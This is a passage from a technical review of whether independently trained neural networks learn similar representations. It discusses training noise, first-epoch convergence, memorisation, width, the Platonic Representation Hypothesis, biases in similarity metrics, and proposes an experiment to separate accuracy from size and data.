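e is the mismatch in the final layer, θ is the required quality of the match, and L limits how much an error can grow from one layer to the one before it. The errors multiply, so with L = 2 in each of ten layers, the product is about a million. For a layer of 100 units and θ = 0.9, the formula gives no guarantee once e exceeds about 0.001.

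Kapoor and colleagues' one-to-one scores were well below perfect, especially in deep layers, so at least one of the conditions must fail in real networks. For transformers, the theory predicts that individual hidden units inside each block will match across networks, but that individual entries in the main list of numbers passed from block to block will not. The second prediction agrees with the finding that class tokens have no shared axes. The prediction about hidden units still needs testing.

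The theorems don't fully explain why strong features in particular recur. They apply to every used unit, however little variance it has, so they give no reason for weak features to be missing. The approximate version may help, because an error of a given size is a larger fraction of a weak unit's variation, so a smaller error would spoil its match.

### Noise can select one of many equivalent solutions

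Even two networks that compute the same function can divide the work between their layers differently. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows how training noise could remove this difference. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each update from a small random batch of images. To a first approximation, this is like adding a penalty to the loss, equal to the learning rate times the average squared length of the gradient.

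In the linear network from before, with two modes that both have a strength of 4, any a and b with ab = 4 will work. Without noise, training keeps a² − b² constant, so the final values of a and b depend on their initial values.

| Solution | First mode | Second mode | Variances in the hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A, no noise | a = 1, b = 4 | a = 4, b = 1 | 1 and 16 |
| Network B, no noise | a = 4, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 4 | 16 and 1 |
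| Either network, with noise | a = 2, b = 2 | a = 2, b = 2 | 4 and 4 |

Without noise, A and B give identical outputs, but the direction that dominates one network is weak in the other, and their CKA is only 0.12. If the inputs and the random errors in the labels are both uncorrelated and of equal variance, the noise penalty is proportional to a² + b², which is 17 for each mode in the first two rows and 8 in the last. Both networks therefore drift towards a = b = 2, where their CKA is 1. This drift also gives a reason for the balance between a and b that Saxe and colleagues had to assume.

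Ziyin and Chuang prove a much more general version. Their linear networks can differ in depth and width, sit between different fixed layers, and receive differently mixed versions of the same inputs. If the networks are wide enough for the task and reach the lowest loss including the penalty, every layer of one network has the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale. The proof assumes a vanishingly small learning rate and remaining errors that are independent of the images.

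Many things break the result, including noise-free training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), differences in label encoding, and information that only one network receives. Weight decay is common in practice, but it may weaken the result less than this list suggests. In Ziyin and Chuang's example, it makes the representation depend on how the inputs were mixed, so two networks of equal depth that receive the same inputs would still agree at corresponding layers.

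A more serious problem is that the theorem predicts that every layer matches every other. In real convolutional networks, layers most closely resemble their counterparts at a similar depth, and similarity falls towards the output. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between weak and strong directions. It does explain how networks that already compute the same thing could come to represent each feature with the same strength.

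### Most similarity appears in the first epoch

These mechanisms would operate at different times, so it helps to know when networks become similar. Kapoor and colleagues tracked the Procrustes similarity of their convolutional pairs and found that most of the increase came in the first epoch, long before accuracy levelled off. Training lasted 80 epochs on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-100.

Two networks at the same early stage might resemble each other only because both are passing through the same temporary state. To check this, Kapoor and colleagues compared the partly trained networks with a fully trained one. Similarity again rose sharply in the first epoch and then flattened, so the early representations already had much in common with those of the fully trained network. Two networks trained without labels showed the same timing. In vision transformers, only the layer that first encodes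 the image showed a systematic increase in similarity after the first epoch.

The explanations lead one to expect different timing.

| Explanation | When similarity should appear | Agreement with the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong modes come first | Early for strong directions, late for weak ones | Good |
| Image statistics | Early, with little help from labels | Good, especially in early layers |
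| Averaging over wide layers | Already before training | Only in early layers |
| Easy features | Early, or before training | Plausible |
| Few solutions to a hard task | As accuracy approaches its peak | Poor |
| Training noise | Late, as networks drift between equivalent solutions | Poor |

Unstable weak components are missing from the table because that problem can arise at any stage.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics, architecture and early training dynamics do more to make networks similar than the final solution to the task does. They say this challenges the idea that networks become similar because only a few solutions perform well. The result does count against that idea as the main explanation, because if high accuracy required networks to be similar, they should keep getting more alike as accuracy rises.

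Even if similarity between networks levels off early in training, the task may still matter, because a network can learn a lot about its task from the roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs in the first epoch on ImageNet. In the linear example, the strongest mode is complete by time 2, while the other two have reached 5% and 1% of their strength. The strongest mode then makes up about 99% of the hidden layer's variance, so two networks would already look almost identical, although any distinction that depends on the weaker modes would still be almost entirely missing. Similarity therefore levels off long before performance does, even though the task determines which modes are strong.

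Other evidence also points to the task. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, networks trained on different properties of the same kind of pictures were less similar to each other than to untrained networks. Since the images and architecture were the same, those factors alone can't explain why trained networks are alike.

The first-epoch result is also too coarse to test Yamins and Nayebi's theorems. The theorems concern individual units in fully trained networks, whereas the Procrustes score doesn't depend on which units carry a feature and mostly reflects strong directions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss gradual changes and that they don't know when in the first epoch the rise occurs. Weak features could continue to converge for the rest of training with little effect on the score. The late components in Chen and Bonner's ResNet-50 show that weak features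 keep changing, but Chen and Bonner compared each network only with its own final state, so it remains unknown whether different networks end up with the same weak features.

A better test would train pairs of networks on the same images for one epoch. In some pairs, both networks would get the true labels, and in others, each would get its own random labels. Scoring strong and weak components separately, at many points within the epoch, would show how much of the early similarity comes from the images alone.

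## Whether better-performing networks learn more similar features

The idea that better networks are more alike combines three claims:

- Networks that generalise, meaning they do well on new images, are more alike than networks that only memorise their training labels.
- Wider or larger networks are more alike than smaller ones.
- Among networks that all do the task well, the more accurate ones are more alike.

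Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. Experiments support the claim about memorisation well. The claim about size holds for small networks trained in the same way, but researchers dispute it for large ones. The evidence conflicts on the claim about accuracy, which is what people usually mean when they say that better networks learn more similar features.

### Generalising and memorising

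In the best-known comparison, from 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained two groups of five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all with the same design. One group received the true labels. The other five networks all received the same set of shuffled labels, so they could reach a near-zero training loss only by memorising. The researchers then compared every pair of networks with projection-weighted CCA on the training images.

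In early layers, networks trained on true labels resembled each other as much as networks that had memorised wrong labels did. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more alike. The memorising networks resembled each other no more than they resembled a network trained on true labels, although they had all memorised the same wrong labels. At the output layer, the networks within each group looked nearly identical on training images, because every network had learned to reproduce its labels. On test images, only the networks trained on true labels still agreed.

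A wheel detector helps a network classify thousands of correctly labelled cars and trucks, so most networks will learn one. If the labels are random, no visible property predicts them on new images, and a network can use any quirk that distinguishes the training images.

But a network trained on shuffled labels should classify new images no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The experiment therefore compares networks that can do the task with networks that can't, and it can't show whether networks with 90% accuracy learn more similar features than networks with 80%. Even the networks trained on true labels differed considerably in later layers.

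*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) provides intermediate cases. *Stitching* joins the early layers of network B to the late layers of network A through one small layer, and only that layer is trained. For convolutional networks, it takes weighted sums of B's units separately at each position. The *stitching penalty* is the error of the combined network minus the error of A. If A misclassifies 8% of test images and the combined network misclassifies 10%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

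Bansal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced by random ones, then stitched the early layers of each to a network trained on clean labels. The first half of the layers worked as well as the clean network's own with 10% or 50% random labels, but not with 100%. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects was also good enough. Early layers therefore become interchangeable even when half the labels are random, while later layers depend more on the labels.

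In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) also varied the share of random labels. They trained pairs of identical convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and measured how well an image's nearest neighbour in one network predicts closeness in the other. In the second-to-last layer, networks trained with fewer random labels were more alike. Together, these experiments suggest that networks gradually become more alike as the labels become more predictable from the images.

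### Wider networks

Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five CIFAR-10 networks at 13 widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of units in every layer. Wider networks were much more similar to each other than narrower ones were. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96, and the researchers suggested that this distance could predict test accuracy without a validation set.

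This correlation is very strong, but it can't show that accuracy makes networks alike, because width and accuracy rose together. If the averaging argument from the previous section is right, wider layers become more alike even when their accuracy doesn't change. Separating the two effects would require networks of the same width with different accuracies, or networks of different widths with the same accuracy.

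To control for the number of units, the researchers always compared a random sample of 128 units from the final convolutional layer, which has 128 units in the narrowest networks and 3,584 in the widest. The sampling leaves out most of a wide layer, so if anything it should make wide networks look less alike.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, found the same trend in a simpler setting, where wider networks were more alike. They trained 20 small networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points on a plane by their angle, and kept only those with over 90% accuracy. The layer they compared always had two units, so the trend can't be due to comparing more units in wider networks. Differences in accuracy could still explain it, because in the six-class task all 20 of the widest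 networks passed the 90% threshold, but only 16 of the narrowest did.

When Bansal and colleagues stitched early layers from a wide ResNet-18 to late layers from a narrow one, the narrow network improved, but the reverse didn't work. More training images and longer training had similar effects. For example, early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved one trained on 10,000. Better networks thus seem to contain improved versions of features that weaker networks already use. This similarity is between better and worse networks, so it doesn't imply that two good networks are more alike than two bad ones.

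### Larger networks and the Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader proposal that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow in size and ability. This would happen despite differences in architecture, training task and data, and even between image and text networks. The hypothesis is that they are all learning to represent the same underlying reality, and its name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

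*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the reported convergence comes from how researchers measure it. The paper identifies one problem involving network width and another involving depth.

A wide layer can raise a similarity score by chance. Take two layers of equal width whose units all have the same variance and are unrelated. Linear CKA should be zero, but its usual estimate is about

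width / (width + number of images)

With 1,000 images, this is 0.09 for 100 units, 0.50 for 1,000 units and 0.80 for 4,000 units. The effect is smaller in real layers because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Even so, a researcher who compares wider and wider networks on the same images could see convergence where there is none.

Depth inflates the similarity score if researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

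Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by comparing each score with what chance would produce. After this correction, they found little evidence that the *global* geometry of representations, meaning the overall arrangement of all the images, converges. *Local* similarity remained, so different networks still tended to place the same images close together. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis and leave open why only neighbourhoods would converge.

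Local scores are less vulnerable to the width problem. A common one finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many the two networks share. With 1,000 images, two unrelated networks share about 1% of these neighbours on average, regardless of layer width. But local similarity can be well above chance without growing as networks become larger or more accurate, so finding that it remains after correction doesn't by itself establish a trend.

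In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the larger vision models generally matched each other more closely, both in which images were neighbours and in a sparse skeleton of links spanning the whole image set. The trend was clear when two networks only had to give a shared link roughly similar values, but the agreement weakened as the required precision increased. The networks seem to be more alike in which images they group together than in exactly how similarly they represent those images.

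The skeleton result may be compatible with the finding that only neighbourhoods converge, although the two seem to conflict. A skeleton leaves out most of the distances between images that a measure such as CKA uses, so skeletons could become more alike across networks without CKA rising.

Among the 162 networks studied by Mahner and colleagues, the number of parameters had a correlation of only 0.08 with average universality. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.23, which excludes a strong relation. These networks also differ in architecture, task and training data, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments that varied only width. But it suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to how similar the features of two off-the-shelf networks are.

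### Accuracy among competent networks

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct support for the accuracy claim. The researchers recorded pretrained vision models' responses to a large set of natural photographs and reduced each representation to its first 300 principal components. They then used regression to predict one network's representation from another's, scored the predictions on held-out images, and averaged the R² over both directions.

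Yu and colleagues grouped the networks by ImageNet accuracy and found that the average similarity within a group rose with each step up in accuracy. Networks more similar to the most accurate one also tended to be more accurate. Unrelated networks can't predict each other on held-out images, so wide layers don't raise this score by chance. The objection about width therefore mostly doesn't apply here.

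They also found that networks with a lower *local intrinsic dimension* were more accurate and more alike. This dimension measures the number of independent ways images vary within a small neighbourhood of the representation. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours if the points fill a flat sheet, which has dimension 2, and about eight times as many if they fill a solid block, which has dimension 3. The dimension can be this low even in a layer with thousands of units. Larger models and training sets tended to lower the local dimension. The dimension of larger regions predicted similarity less well.

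Mahner and colleagues found no such relation. Across 101 networks, the rank correlation between universality and ImageNet accuracy was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.23 to 0.16. A weak positive relation remains possible, but not one as strong as in the 2018 width experiment, where the correlation between accuracy and distance was −0.96.

Several experiments also show that networks with similar accuracy can differ internally. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at various learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The networks fell into five clusters corresponding to their learning rates, although all reached similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy.

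Nielsen and colleagues proved that two classifiers can come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have very different representations. For example, a classifier might place the images of each class in a cluster on a circle, then score each class by multiplying an image's position by a list of weights for that class. If the weights are large enough, the nearest class gets almost all the probability regardless of which classes are next to it, so rearranging the clusters around the circle has almost no effect on the output. In their simulation, larger weights reduced the KL divergence between two networks' output probabilities from 0.89 to 0.0001, where zero means identical outputs. The similarity of the networks' representations, measured by mean CCA, never rose above 0.001.

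Something similar happened with ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The truck cluster was between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA was only 0.55.

The networks in this experiment were unusual because their final representation had only two dimensions. In two dimensions, the ten classes have to be arranged in some order, and different orders give different representations. With nine or more dimensions, all ten classes can be equally far apart, and any two such arrangements match after a rotation or reflection. The experiment shows that a similar loss doesn't guarantee similar representations, but the problem may be much smaller in a normal layer with hundreds of units.

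*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether the order of training leaves a lasting difference. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits with identical batches.

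In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. At that point, their average CKA over two layers was only about 0.86. In a longer run with five pairs, it was 0.85 after 10,000 updates and 0.81 after 50,000, so further training on the same images did not make the networks' representations more similar. With 500 examples per digit, new linear classifiers trained on either network's representation performed within half a percentage point of each other.

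A CKA of 0.86 is hard to interpret because Mutlu doesn't compare it with the CKA of two networks that differ only in seed. If such networks also scored 0.86, training order would matter no more than the starting weights. The two networks also behaved differently despite their matched accuracy. After 10,000 updates, their error rates averaged 1.4% and 1.5%, and they gave different answers on 2.7% of images. If these figures come from the same images, the networks made almost none of the same mistakes.

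### Can a better group be less alike?

Umar and Laio make a stronger claim, that one group of networks can outperform another while its members are less alike. They derived this for linear networks with one hidden layer, which learned to predict a weighted sum of their inputs plus random noise. Each network received its own training examples. Let α be the number of examples divided by the number of inputs, and S the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. The correlation ρ between what two networks learn is

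ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

| Examples per input, α | ρ when S = 1 | ρ when S = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Similarity drops to zero at the *interpolation threshold*, where a network has just enough capacity to fit every training example exactly. Fitting the noise as well as the signal requires extreme weights, and these weights have nothing in common across networks because each network is trained on different noise. With more examples, the network can't fit all the noise and averages over it instead.

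When α is above 1, the prediction error is the same for both values of S, yet the networks with the stronger signal are more alike. When α is very small, those networks are again more alike but have a larger error. These results seem to be strong evidence against the accuracy claim only when error is measured in absolute terms. The standard error formulas for this type of regression imply that the noise stayed fixed while the signal grew. At α = 0.2 and a noise variance of 1, the error is 1.05 for S = 1 and 4.25 for S = 5. As a share of the signal's variance, it is 105% and 85%, so the networks that are more alike also do better. The same is true at α = 2, where the shares are 100% and 20%.

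An exception remains when S is 1. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 examples per input raises the correlation from 0.09 to 0.17 but also raises the error from 1.05 to 1.5. However, both groups predict worse than a network that always outputs zero, so this is weak evidence about competent networks.

Umar and Laio found the same dip in similarity in ReLU networks and on CIFAR-10, with training sets from 100 to 25,000 images. On CIFAR-10, test error peaked near the same threshold, so accuracy and similarity fell together. Adding training images can therefore make networks less alike for a while, even if adding more eventually makes them more alike.

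### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they compare networks over different ranges of accuracy. If two networks each classify 90% of images correctly, they must give the same answer on at least 80% of them. At 60% accuracy, the minimum is 20%. High accuracy therefore guarantees some similarity near the output, and this effect will be clear in a study that includes both very good and very poor networks. It is hard to detect when the networks have similar accuracies. If accuracy and similarity are linearly related with a correlation of 0.8, choosing networks whose accuracies vary only a fifth as much reduces the correlation to about 0.26.

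This could explain why the 2018 width experiment found a much stronger relation than Mahner and colleagues did. It's a less convincing explanation for the conflict with Yu and colleagues, who also used pretrained networks and ImageNet accuracy. But Yu and colleagues compared networks within groups of similar accuracy, whereas a universality score averages over all the other networks in the set.

Suppose a set has 10 accurate networks and 90 less accurate ones. Any two accurate networks have a similarity of 0.4, and every other pair has 0.2. Comparing within groups gives 0.4 for the accurate networks and 0.2 for the rest. Averaging each network's similarity to all the others gives 0.22 for the accurate networks and 0.20 for the rest, a difference that would be easy to miss. Both results would be correct, but only the comparison within groups tests whether accurate networks resemble each other.

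Shared training data or similar training recipes may also explain some of the similarity. The networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy are probably more likely to have trained on ImageNet or overlapping web collections, and to have used similar recipes. Networks don't need to train on the same images to learn similar features. Bansal and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on separate sets of images and could still stitch them together with little loss in accuracy. But both sets came from the same collection, with the same ten classes and style of picture.

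Whether a score measures whole representations or single features matters at least as much. Suppose two networks share ten strong features and nothing else. If these features carry half the variance, R² is 0.5. If a more accurate pair also shares only ten features, but they carry 80% of the variance, R² is 0.8. A universality score that counts 50 dimensions equally would not rise, because the number of shared features is the same. Yu and colleagues found lower local dimension in accurate networks, which might go along with such a concentration of variance. Keeping 300 components from every network doesn't prevent this, because the variance can still be distributed very differently among them.

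The distinction between local and global similarity explains some conflicts but not this one. In the CIFAR-10 example with the rearranged clusters, images of the same class stay together in both networks, so a local measure could give a high score while CCA is low. But the similarity tables that Mahner and colleagues decompose also depend mainly on which images are close together, and they found no relation between universality and accuracy. Yu and colleagues found their trend with regression, a global measure.

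Stitching is less strict than any of these measures because it is unaffected by features the receiving network doesn't use. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer would lower CKA, but the joining layer could give those units zero weight. In the stitching experiments, CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without labels had a CKA from 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points. A low penalty therefore shows that one network can use another's features, which is weaker than showing that both have the same features in the same proportions.

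### Separating accuracy from size and data

To test the accuracy claim properly, researchers would have to vary accuracy while holding size and data constant. They could train one architecture at three widths and on three amounts of data, such as an eighth, a quarter and a half of ImageNet. For each of the nine combinations, they would train six networks with different seeds, three on one set of images and three on a separate set of the same size, for a total of 54 networks. Each combination would give six pairs of networks trained on the same images and nine pairs trained on different images.

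Accuracy also has to vary within each combination. The easiest way to vary it is to save the networks at many points during training, but accuracy then rises with training time. A second version of the experiment could keep training time fixed and lower accuracy by changing the learning rate. Random labels would be a poor way to lower accuracy because they reduce similarity directly.

The researchers would then plot similarity against accuracy for each combination.

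| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| All the curves rise and coincide | Accuracy, or something closely tied to it, predicts similarity |
| Wider networks have higher curves | Width increases similarity at equal accuracy |
| Pairs that saw the same images have higher curves | Shared images add to similarity |
| Early stopping and learning rate give different curves | How a network reached its accuracy matters, not only the accuracy itself |

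Every comparison should use the same number of sampled units and the same held-out photographs, and researchers should choose the layers in advance. Repeating the analysis on photographs that all 54 networks classify correctly would show how much of the trend comes from agreement on the answers. It would also help to report neighbour overlap and score strong and weak features separately, because accurate networks may share more of their variance without sharing more features. Since each network appears in several pairs, the confidence intervals should come from resampling networks rather than pairs.

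As a first step, one could test this without training any networks, by taking Mahner and colleagues' published dimensions for the 64 ImageNet-1K classifiers, sorting the networks by accuracy and computing the universality scores only within groups of similar accuracy. If the scores rise with accuracy, averaging over the whole set had hidden the relation. If they don't, the next step would be to apply Yu and colleagues' regression measure to the same 64 networks.
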